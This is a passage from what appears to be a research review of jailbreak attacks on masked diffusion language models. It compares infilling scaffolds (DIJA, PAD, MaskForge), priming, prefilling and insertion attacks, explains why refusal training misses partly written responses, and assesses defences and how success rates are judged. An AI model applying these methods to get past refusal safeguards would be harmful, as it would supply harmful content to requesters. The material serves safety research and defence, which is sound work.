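The position experiments fixed whole phrases in place before decoding began. Yamabe and Sakuma asked how little compliant text is enough for the attack to work, and what happens if it appears partway through decoding. At a chosen step, they replaced the denoiser's predictions with a harmful response from another model. The decoder then randomly re-masked most of that response and continued. With 128 tokens and 128 steps, intervening at step 1 leaves about one token of the harmful response in place, and intervening at step 16 leaves about 16.

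They ran this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set, and used GPT-4o as the judge. These are averages over three runs:

| Step of the intervention | None | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2.0% | 17.3% | 44.0% | 68.7% | 88.7% | 96.7% |

Yamabe and Sakuma call this the priming vulnerability, in which compliant tokens that appear during decoding steer the rest of the response towards compliance. The result does not seem to depend on the judge, since the rate for a single token was 15.0% when Llama-Guard-3 was the judge. Random masking determined which tokens survived, so they did not have to be important words. With four surviving tokens, the probability of a stock refusal was close to zero.

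The right-hand columns of the table are weaker evidence of a weakness in the model itself than the left-hand columns. At step 32, about a quarter of the final response comes from the attacker's text, so the model writes less of it and has less room to refuse.

Wang and colleagues found that tokens committed in the earliest steps have the most influence, which seems to be the opposite conclusion about timing. They call this pattern shallow-step alignment. They tested it by having the decoder commit a refusal word at a chosen step if one was already the model's top prediction at some position in the response. Doing this in the first few steps made base models safer, but doing it after about step 8 had little effect.

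The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Wang and colleagues committed one word at a time, and a single word has less influence when many others are already in place. Their late interventions may also have happened less often, because the decoder intervened only when a refusal word ranked first. In Yamabe and Sakuma's experiment, a later intervention added more words. Together, the findings suggest that the share of committed text that comes from the intervention matters more than when the intervention happens.

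Priming also helps attackers who cannot edit the response. Yamabe and Sakuma used it to design an attack that changes only the user's message. The attack succeeded on 58.0% of requests to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, compared with 20.0% for a version that did not exploit priming.

### Later insertions in autoregressive models

Autoregressive models are also vulnerable to text inserted after the opening of a response. Lyu and colleagues tested them with what they call random insertion. They cut off a written refusal at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. In the novel, the response might decline for two sentences and then continue with "The murderer is the". Prefilling is the special case in which the cut comes at the beginning.

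They then tested whether training against prefilling also protects against insertion. Using a method from Qi and colleagues, they fine-tuned three models to refuse even after a harmful opening of 50 tokens. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI for harmful text of different lengths.

| Model trained against prefilling | Attack | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
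| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Prefilling | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| | Insertion | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prefilling | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| | Insertion | 18.3% | 23.7% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Prefilling | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |
| | Insertion | 13.2% | 17.0% | 23.3% | 24.8% |

The training partly carried over to insertion. A version of Llama-2 with only ordinary refusal training had rates between 75% and 86% under both attacks, so every figure for Llama-2 in the table is a large improvement. But insertion remained more effective than prefilling in every comparison. On the two newer models, the gap was wider for short insertions than for long ones. On Gemma, it shrank to 1.3 percentage points at 75 tokens and 2.2 at 100, which could easily be noise.

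Training on insertions had a similar limit. It cut the success rate of insertion attacks on Gemma to between 0.3% and 6.6%, but prefilling attacks still succeeded 13.8% to 29.2% of the time, more often than they did against the version trained on prefilling.

An insertion is still an opening under the earlier count, because the refusal and the harmful words form one unbroken run and the model writes only what comes after. Insertion therefore changes the content of the opening but not the pattern of pinned and masked positions. An autoregressive model allows only 12 such patterns in a 12-token response, and even among these, protection against one kind of opening only partly covered another. For a masked diffusion model, protection must also cover the 4,083 patterns in which pinned text follows a gap.

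## Why refusal training does not cover infilling

Refusal training teaches a masked diffusion model to decline a harmful request when the response is still blank. A scaffold puts the same request next to a response that has already begun to comply. Four premises explain why the training does not carry over:

1. In refusal data, every harmful request comes with a refusal, so the response text that the denoiser sees next to such a request is always part of a refusal.
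2. Pretraining taught the denoiser to fill gaps in all kinds of text, under every pattern of masks.
3. Decoding cannot withdraw a pinned token.
4. A refusal seldom fits around text that has begun to comply.

If these premises hold, refusal training has little effect on what the model writes in a scaffold's slots, and the answer depends on the gap-filling skill the model learned before that training.

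### The missing case in the training data

Suppose the developer of the model that protects a novel's ending fine-tunes it to answer requests for the murderer's name with "I can't reveal the ending". Fine-tuning masks random words in this refusal, so the denoiser may see "I □ reveal the □" or "□ can't □ □ ending", and it learns to restore the missing words. Masking the refusal never produces "The murderer is the □".

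| Request | Visible part of the response | Where the denoiser practised this | What it learned to fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question | Part of an answer | Instruction tuning | The rest of the answer |
| The murderer's name | Nothing | Refusal training | A refusal |
| The murderer's name | Part of a refusal | Refusal training | The rest of the refusal |
| The murderer's name | Part of a compliant answer | Pretraining, if anywhere | The rest of the answer |

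The last row is the masked-infilling jailbreak. Any training the denoiser had on this case came from texts such as a review that reveals the ending of a murder mystery, where the correct infill was the murderer's name.

Yamabe and Sakuma attribute the priming vulnerability to this gap. They argue that standard safety training lowers the probability of a harmful response only when decoding starts from a fully masked response, so the model never learns to recover once compliant tokens have appeared. This is slightly too simple, because fine-tuning masks refusals at every rate, so the denoiser also trains on partly visible refusals, though these probably teach it little.

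The training loss makes it possible to work out how much weight each case gets. Take a refusal of $L$ tokens, ignoring any padding, and count the copies in which exactly $k$ tokens are visible. With a uniform masking rate $t$ and the usual factor $1/t$, their expected weight is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\,(L-k)\binom{L}{k}\,t^{L-k}(1-t)^k\,dt = 1$$

for every $k$ from 0 to $L-1$. Each number of visible tokens therefore gets an equal share of the training. For a refusal of 20 tokens, fully masked copies account for 5% of the weight, and copies that show at least one word of the refusal account for the other 95%.

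Most of that 95% goes to something the model could already do. The LLaDA base model, which had no fine-tuning, rarely gave an unsafe response when Wang and colleagues fixed a refusal phrase at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning about autoregressive models therefore suggests that refusal training mainly changes how a denoiser fills in a blank or nearly blank response, although their proof does not cover diffusion models.

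Lyu and colleagues found that two Llama base models had the same tendency to continue harmful answers as to continue refusals. A model with this tendency will extend whichever kind of response its context already contains.

The decoding rule makes pinned text permanent. As a result, a token fixed at an early step becomes context for every later step, an effect that *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calls "denoising-path dependence."

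The fourth premise is the weakest. "The murderer is the □" has no room for a refusal if the slot holds one word, but a longer slot could hold "one person I will not name". A refusal around pinned text is therefore unlikely but possible, and the argument's strength depends on how unlikely it is.

A model may refuse harmful infilling requests even if its refusal training included no examples of them. Neural networks often handle inputs unlike any in their training, and the harmful request stays in the model's input throughout the attack. The model could have learned a broader rule to decline such requests whatever the response already contains. The premises give a reason to expect that it did not, but only experiments can show whether it did.

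### The conditioning argument

A separate argument shows that the model could comply even if training had worked perfectly. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 98% of the time and complies 2% of the time. An attacker pins some text that would turn up in one in a hundred compliant responses, but in only one in a million refusals. Let $C$ stand for compliance, $R$ for refusal and $x_P$ for the pinned text. Bayes' rule gives the odds of compliance once the text is in place:

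$$\frac{P(C \mid x_P)}{P(R \mid x_P)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(x_P \mid C)}{P(x_P \mid R)} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.01}{0.000001} \approx 204$$

Odds of 204 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 99.5%, so a denoiser that had learned this distribution perfectly would comply almost every time the response contained the pinned text. The problem is therefore in the training target as well as in the coverage of the data.

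Refusing more often from a blank start helps only slowly. The pinned text multiplies the odds of compliance by 10,000, so the model needs a refusal rate high enough to outweigh that factor:

| Refusal rate from a blank response | Compliance once the text is pinned |
|---|---|
| 98% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 90.9% |
| 99.99% | 50.0% |
| 99.999% | 9.1% |
| 99.9999% | 1.0% |

A benchmark of a few hundred requests cannot distinguish the last three rows, since a model at any of those rates would probably refuse every plain request in it. The attacker can also raise the factor again by pinning more text.

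Yamabe and Sakuma make this argument informally. They point out that a harmful response is more probable once some compliant tokens are visible than it is from a blank start, so lowering its probability from a blank start does not guarantee lowering it when those tokens are visible. In the extreme case, training makes the scaffold and the completed sentence less likely by the same factor, and "doctor" is still as likely to fill "The murderer is the □" as before.

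Even if the target is to refuse every time, with no 2% left over, the problem with coverage remains. $P(C)$ is then zero, and a perfect denoiser would refuse whatever text the attacker pinned. But the model would have to learn to do this from refusals that contain the pinned text. If one refusal in a million contains it, a training set of several thousand refusals would almost certainly include none.

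The numbers in this example are invented, but Yamabe and Sakuma's experiment with inserted tokens gives a rough idea of real ones. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, inserting one token of a harmful response multiplied the odds of compliance by about 10, eight tokens by about 108 and sixteen by about 385. These factors are approximate because the model initially complied with only two requests in a hundred, and some requests were surely easier than others. The factors grow far more slowly than they would if each token were independent evidence, which makes sense given that a random process selected the tokens. Still, a factor of a few hundred is enough to make a model that refuses 98% of requests comply with most of them.

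To cut compliance to 1% in the example without changing the blank-start refusal rate, about 2% of refusals would have to contain the pinned text. Ordinary refusals never contain it, so a developer has to construct refusals that do. Jeung and colleagues did this for their defence, A2D, by training models to end the response from within harmful text.

### How quickly the effect of safety training fades

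If refusal training mainly affects blank responses, a safety-trained model should resemble its base model more and more as a harmful answer fills in. Jeung and colleagues tested this by adapting the token-by-token comparison that Qi and colleagues had used on autoregressive models. They took 150 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and had the LLaDA base model write a harmful response to each. They then revealed each response one token at a time and compared the two models' predictions for the next token to appear:

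$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid q, y_{S_{k-1}})_{i_k} \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q, y_{S_{k-1}})_{i_k}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the harmful response, $S_{k-1}$ is the set of positions already revealed, and $i_k$ is the position that comes next.

For both LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then dropped quickly. Jeung and colleagues repeated the measurement while revealing tokens left to right, most confident first, and in random order, and found the same drop each time. The random order is the most informative because its first few tokens come from all over the response. The effect of safety training faded once a little harmful text was visible anywhere in the response.

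Part of the drop could occur simply because the remaining words become easier to predict as a text fills in, so any two competent models will tend to agree on them. A comparison on harmless responses would show how much of the drop comes from this. A version of LLaDA-1.5 with A2D training stayed far from the base model throughout, which suggests that predictability is not the whole explanation. The evidence also comes from only two models, both in the LLaDA family.

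### What further training changed

Jeung and colleagues also gave three models more training and attacked them again. They compared three standard methods:

- **Refusal training** used harmful requests from BeaverTails, each paired with a full refusal.
- **Ordinary fine-tuning** used only safe examples with helpful answers.
- **Preference training** used pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one harmful, and taught the model to favour the safe one.

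The tests used 160 requests from HarmBench. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over three runs. In the "blank start" column, the model received fixed prompts and its response began fully masked.

| Model | Further training | Blank start | Prefilling | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | None | 14.6 | 69.6 | 82.9 |
| | Refusal | 5.0 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| | Ordinary | 44.0 | 56.9 | 78.8 |
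| | Preference | 2.5 | 9.0 | 45.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | None | 12.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| | Refusal | 7.1 | 66.0 | 80.6 |
| | Ordinary | 45.6 | 60.4 | 80.6 |
| | Preference | 11.0 | 57.3 | 72.5 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | None | 0.2 | 64.0 | 84.4 |
| | Refusal | 0.0 | 34.4 | 85.4 |
| | Ordinary | 31.5 | 63.1 | 89.4 |
| | Preference | 0.0 | 12.7 | 68.1 |

Refusal training cut LLaDA's attack success rate by about two-thirds when the response started blank, the case it was meant for. Against DIJA, it lowered the rate by only 3.3 percentage points, or roughly five requests out of 160. On Dream, it nearly halved the success of prefilling but had no measurable effect on DIJA. The training therefore generalized a little beyond blank responses, to text that continues from a compliant opening, but not to text with gaps in it.

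Fine-tuning LLaDA on helpful answers damaged its refusals so badly that it failed on 44.0% of requests from a blank start, nearly nine times the rate of the refusal-trained version. Yet DIJA succeeded against the two versions almost equally often, at 78.8% and 79.6%. How readily a model refuses from a blank start appears almost unrelated to how it responds to a scaffold, as the conditioning argument predicts for any realistic refusal rate.

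Preference training worked better, possibly because it shows the denoiser harmful requests with partly masked compliance. The method estimates how probable the model finds each response in a pair. For a diffusion model, it does this by masking the response at random rates and scoring the denoiser's predictions for the hidden tokens. It scores both the safe and the harmful response, and training lowers the probability of the missing harmful words. This removes the first of the four premises. However, the loss doesn't specify what should fill those gaps instead, which may be why DIJA still succeeded against LLaDA five times as often as prefilling did.

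DIJA also succeeded more often than prefilling on other sets of requests. Against LLaDA with preference training, prefilling succeeded on 1.3% of AdvBench requests and DIJA on 11.3%. On JailbreakBench, the rates were 7.5% and 22.5%. The gaps were wider for Dream, where prefilling succeeded on 7.5% of AdvBench requests and DIJA on 60.0%. On JailbreakBench, the rates were 18.8% and 45.0%.

Preference training's advantage over refusal training may not come entirely from the masked harmful responses, because it also used a different dataset and about three times as much computation per example. It helped much less on LLaDA-1.5, where prefilling still succeeded 57.3% of the time, even though that model is closely related to LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The 45.0% figure is the best result among three models and may not be typical.

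The results do not rule out that refusal training could work. Jeung and colleagues adjusted a small set of added weights in models whose original training was already complete. A developer who trained on far more refusals from the start might do better, although the conditioning argument suggests that the improvement would be small for the amount of training.

### Refusals that appear and then disappear

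The final output does not show whether the model came close to refusing, so Wang and colleagues looked for signs of refusal during decoding. For each model, they listed the words that fine-tuning had made more probable early in responses to harmful requests, then removed words that were also common when the model answered programming problems. They recorded a refusal signal whenever a listed word was the denoiser's top prediction at one of the first 16 positions of a response, even if the decoder never committed it.

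| Model | Final response | Refusal signal appeared | Decoder committed a refusal word | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| | Safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | Unsafe | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| | Safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Persistence is the longest unbroken run of steps in which refusal words had a higher total probability than they normally do in harmless responses. In unsafe responses, the refusal signal was weaker and lasted about a third as long or less. Wang and colleagues conclude that these failures occur because other continuations overtake the refusal before the decoder commits it, not because refusal signals are lacking.

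This fits the idea that refusal training and gap-filling compete, with the surrounding text favouring one or the other. In the novel, "sorry" might be the most likely word for an opening slot at step 1, but no longer be once the decoder has written "syringe" after the pinned text "the weapon was the". Li and colleagues saw a similar conflict inside LLaDA-8B-Instruct when they used jailbreak prompts that leave the response blank. In one of the deeper layers, refusal words and compliance words had high probability at different positions in the same step. By the output layer, the predictions had shifted towards one or the other.

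The 98% figure probably overstates how often the model was close to refusing. The ten highest-ranked words on LLaDA's list include "but", "information" and "provide", and Dream's include "really" and "information". All of these can be top predictions in a compliant answer. Screening against programming problems would not remove them, since code contains little ordinary prose. A large difference in commitment rates between safe and unsafe responses is also almost guaranteed, because a response that commits the word "sorry" is usually a refusal.

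It is also unclear how well the result applies to masked-infilling jailbreaks. Against LLaDA-8B-Instruct, DIJA reached only 8.6% on StrongREJECT and 8.0% on JailbreakBench in this study, while Jeung and colleagues measured 82.1% and 87.5%. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues measured a rate of 40.5%. About 85% of the safe responses to DIJA on StrongREJECT followed the model's stock refusal pattern, which suggests that the response often had free space at the start. A scaffold that fills the opening would leave less room for a refusal.

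### Whether parallel decoding is to blame

Wen and colleagues attribute DIJA's success to two properties of diffusion models. First, the denoiser fills each gap to match the text on both sides, which agrees with the argument so far. Second, the model decodes tokens in parallel, so they believe it lacks an autoregressive model's chance to reject harmful text as it develops.

Some of Wen and colleagues' own results count against parallel decoding as the main cause. LLaDA-8B-Instruct complied with none of the plain requests from JailbreakBench, even though the denoiser predicts all masked positions at once for those requests too. They also tried two prompt-only attacks on four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones, and judged the two kinds about equally resistant. If parallel decoding by itself disabled a model's safety training, the diffusion models should have been clearly less resistant.

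He and colleagues go further and argue that diffusion can make a model safer. They report that denoising steps progressively suppress unsafe output under attacks designed for autoregressive models. Their account allows for failures that depend on context, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that iterative parallel decoding gives the model no chance to correct itself.

The autoregressive half of the comparison is doubtful as well. Wen and colleagues give the example of rejecting and resampling a harmful continuation, but developers add that procedure around a model, and they could run a similar check between the steps of a diffusion model. Without such a check, writing one token at a time offers limited protection, as the success of prefilling on autoregressive models shows.

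Jeung and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on decoding order. They ran DIJA against the three models, with no added defence, under five rules for choosing which position to fill next. The "Entropy" rule fills the positions where the denoiser's predictions are least spread out. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Left to right | Right to left | Confidence | Entropy | Random |
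|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 81.3 | 79.4 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 76.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 84.4 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 87.5 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

With 160 requests, chance could produce differences of several points, and no order is consistently better or worse. Left-to-right decoding, the order an autoregressive model uses, gave no protection, so DIJA's success does not depend on the usual decoder filling the most confident positions first.

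A scaffold can strongly control Dream's output even when the model generates text from right to left. In that order, Dream responded to two prompt-only attacks, which leave the response blank, mostly with end-of-text tokens, and the attacks succeeded 0.6% and 0.0% of the time. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to Dream's autoregressive origins, which make writing backwards unstable. DIJA, which gives the model a scaffold to fill in, still succeeded 85.0% of the time under the same conditions, close to its usual rate.

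Li and colleagues found a larger effect of order on Dream. When they replaced confidence-based selection with random selection, DIJA's success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 99.2% to 79.2% against Dream and from 98.7% to 96.0% against LLaDA. Jeung and colleagues found that the same change made a difference of only 1.3 points on Dream. The studies used different requests and judges, and either could explain the discrepancy. Order may therefore matter in some settings, but in Li and colleagues' test the attack still succeeded against Dream on about four in five requests with random selection.

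None of these comparisons isolates the effect of parallel decoding, because order and parallelism are separate choices. A decoder can go from left to right and still commit several tokens at each step, and Jeung and colleagues do not report how many theirs committed. Left-to-right decoding also does not turn a diffusion model into an autoregressive one. When the decoder fills "The murderer is the □", the denoiser can still attend to the pinned words about the motive and weapon later in the text, so the test does not remove the influence of later text.

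Yamabe and Sakuma's experiment comes closer to separating the two. Their decoder committed only about one token per step on average, so the denoiser reprocessed the text before nearly every commitment, yet inserting a single token from a harmful response still made compliance much more likely. Compliant text can evidently steer a model without parallel commitment, although the experiment did not use a DIJA scaffold.

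Committing many tokens at once could still make the model more vulnerable by giving it fewer chances to react to what it has written. To test this, researchers would need to fix the scaffold and the decoding order and vary only the number of tokens committed per step. If Wen and colleagues are right, the attack should become much less successful as that number falls to one. Under the coverage and conditioning arguments, its success rate should change little, because the pinned text is in place before the first step.

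## How often the attacks succeed, and how success is counted

DIJA and PAD both get past refusal training on many requests, but no single figure describes how often. On the JailbreakBench benchmark alone, published success rates for DIJA against LLaDA-8B-Instruct range from 8.0% to 87.5%. Much of the variation comes from how researchers run the attack and who or what judges the responses.

### DIJA on four models

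Wen and colleagues tested DIJA on four models with 400 requests from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. The table compares plain requests with the stronger of two DIJA variants, which differ only in the language model that writes the connecting text.

| Model | Input | HarmBench, keyword judge (%) | HarmBench, trained classifier (%) | JailbreakBench, judge model (%) | StrongREJECT score (0–100) |
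|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Plain | 49.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| | DIJA | 98.0 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 62.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Plain | 48.8 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| | DIJA | 99.3 | 58.8 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | Plain | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | DIJA | 99.0 | 60.5 | 88.0 | 52.2 |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | Plain | 87.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 30.0 |
| | DIJA | 99.0 | 47.3 | 81.0 | 47.6 |

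The keyword judge searches for refusal phrases. The classifier is a language model fine-tuned to recognize harmful compliance, and the JailbreakBench judge is a general-purpose model, Llama-3-70B. The last column is an average harmfulness score, not a success rate.

By the classifier's count, DIJA had the largest effect on Dream, which refused every plain HarmBench request but complied with 60.5% under attack. It had the smallest effect on MMaDA, which already complied with 29.0% of the plain requests. The weaker variant of DIJA also worked on three diffusion models built for programming, whose HarmBench rates ranged from 14.5% to 30.8% without the attack and from 46.5% to 52.8% with it.

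These results are stable within the study. When Wen and colleagues generated new scaffolds and repeated the HarmBench test, the weaker variant scored between 55.0% and 56.3% on LLaDA-8B-Instruct in all three runs.

### Why counting refusal phrases overstates success

A keyword judge counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On HarmBench, DIJA's success rate was 98% to 99% by this method and 47% to 61% by the classifier. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the difference is 38 percentage points, or about 150 responses that contained no refusal phrase but that the classifier did not count as harmful.

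The scaffold is partly responsible for the gap between the two judges, because a short slot has no room for a refusal. If the model filled the slot in "The weapon was the □" with "syringe", "object" or a stray comma, the keyword judge would count any of the three as a success. The effect is clearest for Dream. On plain requests, where the model had a whole response in which to refuse, the two judges' success rates were 2.8% and 0.0%. Under DIJA, they differed by 38.5 points.

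Keyword judges also overstate success when the model has plenty of room to respond. LLaDA-8B-Instruct avoided the listed phrases on 49.8% of plain HarmBench requests, but the classifier found harmful compliance in only 17.7%. A response can be evasive, off topic or poor without containing any of those phrases. He and colleagues found an even wider gap on the same model and benchmark for AutoDAN-Turbo, a prompt-only attack, which scored 65% by keyword and 8% with a model as judge.

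Keyword matching can also undercount successes. Wen and colleagues' keyword list includes "illegal" and "unethical", so a complete harmful answer counts as a failure if it ends with a warning that uses either word. On plain JailbreakBench requests, MMaDA scored 25% by keyword but 33% with the judge model. Some outputs that Zhang and colleagues present as PAD successes contain such warnings.

*JailMeter* (2026) introduced a stricter judge, which counts an attack as successful only if the response follows the harmful intent and gives a complete answer. The test set contains 330 human-labelled responses, none of them refusals, so searching for refusals could not separate the successful attacks from the failed ones. The new judge matched the human labels on 97.27% of the responses.

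Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and compared its ratings with those of two people on 100 DIJA responses. When scores of 3 or more were counted as harmful, GPT-4o agreed with one person on 94% of the responses and with the other on 93%. This agreement supports the harmfulness ratings, but not the success rates in the table, which came from other judges.

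### PAD and the effect of settings

Zhang and colleagues reported higher rates for PAD, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge:

| Model | Plain request | Prefilling | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 0% | 34% | 90% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 6% | 70% | 86% |
| MMaDA-8B-Base | 58% | 88% | 91% |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | 48% | 52% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues used a sample of requests from AdvBench. They do not give its size, but it was probably small. Most of their percentages are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 requests. A side experiment on LLaDA-8B-Instruct includes rates of 77.42% and 87.10%, which match 24 and 27 successes out of 31. With 50 requests, a rate of 86% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so PAD's lead over prefilling on that model is uncertain.

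The result for the LLaDA base model is hard to interpret as a jailbreak. That model had no refusal training to bypass, yet it scored 0% on plain requests. Wang and colleagues, using different requests and a different judge, found that the same model gave unsafe responses 86.3% of the time. A base model often continues a request instead of answering it, and the two judges may have treated such output differently. PAD may have raised the score mainly by giving the model the outline of an answer to complete.

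The PAD column also shows only the most effective of four sets of ordering words. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the other three sets succeeded 74%, 46% and 18% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that generic ordering words worked almost as well as tailored text, but PAD's results suggest that this depends on which ordering words the attacker pins.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report how success varies across settings instead of one figure. In one example, an attack that disguises requests as code succeeded 24% of the time against Claude 2 in one programming language and 74% in another. By that standard, PAD's success rate on LLaDA-8B-Instruct would be reported as a range from 18% to 86%.

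### The same attack in different papers

Two later papers, *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used DIJA as a baseline for new attacks. Together with the studies of defences and decoding, they make it possible to compare DIJA's success rates on one model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The figures are percentages.

| Study | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AdvBench |
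|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 55.5–60.0 | 81.0 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 75.8 | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| Jeung and colleagues | 82.9 | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| Gan and colleagues | – | 70.0 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 40.5 | 8.0 | – |

The table omits Gan and colleagues' HarmBench figures for DIJA, which match the original paper's to the decimal, and He and colleagues' figures, which nearly match. Both sets probably repeat the original results rather than independently confirm them.

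Part of the difference on HarmBench may come from the choice of requests. Wen and colleagues used all 400, while Ma and colleagues drew on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. The full set includes 100 requests for copyrighted text, which a small model may be unable to reproduce even when it complies. If all 100 failed, a 55.5% success rate on the full set would mean 74% on the other 300, close to the 75.8% that Ma and colleagues measured.

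Differences in the requests cannot explain the gap in success rates on JailbreakBench, because Wen, Ma and Gan and their colleagues all used the same 100 requests, but the judges differed. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-235B with HarmBench's judging instructions, and Gan and colleagues used Llama Guard 4. Both groups found a success rate of 70%, compared with 81% when Llama-3-70B was the judge.

Decoding settings probably affect success rates too. Jeung and colleagues chose a response length at which attacks generally did well, to make a demanding test for defences. In Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the scaffolds may have left room for the model to refuse at the start.

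PAD's success rates were also lower in a later test. On AdvBench requests, Ma and colleagues measured 56% on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and 76% on MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, compared with 86% and 97% in the original paper. Comparisons between attacks are therefore more reliable within a study than across studies.

### Attacks built for autoregressive models

Early papers reported that attacks designed for autoregressive models mostly fail against diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, never succeeded. GCG, which adds an optimized string of text to the request, succeeded 2% of the time. GCG succeeded on 16% of requests to LLaDA-1.5 in tests by He and colleagues, who compared this with a published rate of about 50% for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B.

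ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in another task, was an exception in Wen and colleagues' own results. It succeeded on 80% of JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, compared with 81% for DIJA. PAIR's failure was also hard to reproduce. Its HarmBench success rate against the same model was 30.5% in Ma and colleagues' study, 43.6% in Wen and colleagues' and 77.5% in Jeung and colleagues'.

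The strongest evidence against the early claim comes from AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreak prompts. Ma and colleagues found that AutoDAN succeeded on 71.5% of HarmBench requests to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, close to DIJA's 75.8%. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded more often than DIJA, 82.0% to 70.0%. But a few months later, Gan and colleagues tested AutoDAN on the same model and measured only 11.5% on HarmBench and 18.0% on JailbreakBench.

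Different judges are unlikely to explain gaps of 60 points or more. The more likely cause is how each group ran the attack, since prompts found by testing the diffusion model itself could work much better than prompts carried over from another model. In Gan and colleagues' results, AutoDAN succeeded against MMaDA 0.8% of the time, while plain requests succeeded 29.0% of the time, so AutoDAN's low rate is poor evidence that the model is resistant.

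The early claim therefore holds for some attacks as some groups ran them, but not for diffusion models in general. He and colleagues themselves found a prompt-only attack that succeeded on 78% of HarmBench requests to LLaDA-8B-Instruct. In a small manual trial, it also worked on 5 of 10 requests to Google's Gemini Diffusion.

Infilling seems to make the most difference on Dream. In Wen and colleagues' HarmBench tests, no prompt-only attack succeeded against Dream more than 6.7% of the time, while DIJA succeeded 60.5% of the time. The attack by He and colleagues, which was very effective on LLaDA, reached only 14% on Dream. But AutoDAN, a prompt-only attack, succeeded against Dream 53.0% of the time in Ma and colleagues' tests.

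### A newer model and newer attacks

Ma and colleagues also tested LLaDA2.0-mini, the 16-billion-parameter model that decodes in blocks. The older infilling attacks worked much less well on it. These are success rates in percent:

| Requests | Plain | PAD | DIJA | AutoDAN | MaskForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19.1 | 32.3 | 20.7 | 36.5 | 78.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0 | 8.0 | 29.0 | 51.0 | 77.0 |
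| StrongREJECT | 0.3 | 20.8 | 32.9 | 36.0 | 79.0 |

On HarmBench, DIJA succeeded barely more often than plain requests. On the other two sets, the model refused nearly every plain request, but DIJA succeeded about 30% of the time. AutoDAN, which does not use infilling, succeeded more often than both PAD and DIJA on all three sets.

Ma and colleagues suggest that newer safety training closed the specific gaps that fixed templates relied on. LLaDA2.0's design may also have helped, because its denoiser cannot attend to later blocks. Pinned words about the motive and weapon can help determine the murderer's name only if they are in the same block as the name or an earlier one. Giving the same safety training to models with and without this restriction would show which explanation matters more.

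Neither change stopped MaskForge, an attack by Ma and colleagues that adapts the scaffold to each request. It succeeded against LLaDA2.0-mini 77% to 79% of the time. Its average success rate on HarmBench across five models was 79.0%, compared with 64.8% for DIJA. But DIJA did better on MMaDA in all three sets, by 2 to 12.5 percentage points.

Gan and colleagues' attack also uses a different scaffold for each request. It succeeded on 61.3% to 76.5% of HarmBench requests across the four models in the original DIJA study. Gan and colleagues list rates of 47.3% to 60.5% for DIJA. They did not test LLaDA2.0-mini.

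MaskForge's lead may be somewhat inflated. A small Qwen3 model guided the attack and a larger one judged the results, so the attack may have partly adapted to what Qwen3 models classify as harmful. MaskForge's rates on the three main benchmarks are also all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 requests each, while many of DIJA's are not, so the two attacks may have been tested on different numbers of requests. Still, MaskForge leads DIJA by 46 to 57 points on LLaDA2.0-mini, which is probably too much for these problems to explain.

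### What the model contributes

A judge that reads a finished response also reads the words the attacker wrote. If the attacker's text already contains most of the answer, the judge may count the response as harmful even if the model added nothing. For example, suppose a model has been told not to reveal that the murderer in a novel is the doctor. If the attacker writes "The murderer is the doctor" and the model fills in only the full stop, the judge may still count the ending as revealed.

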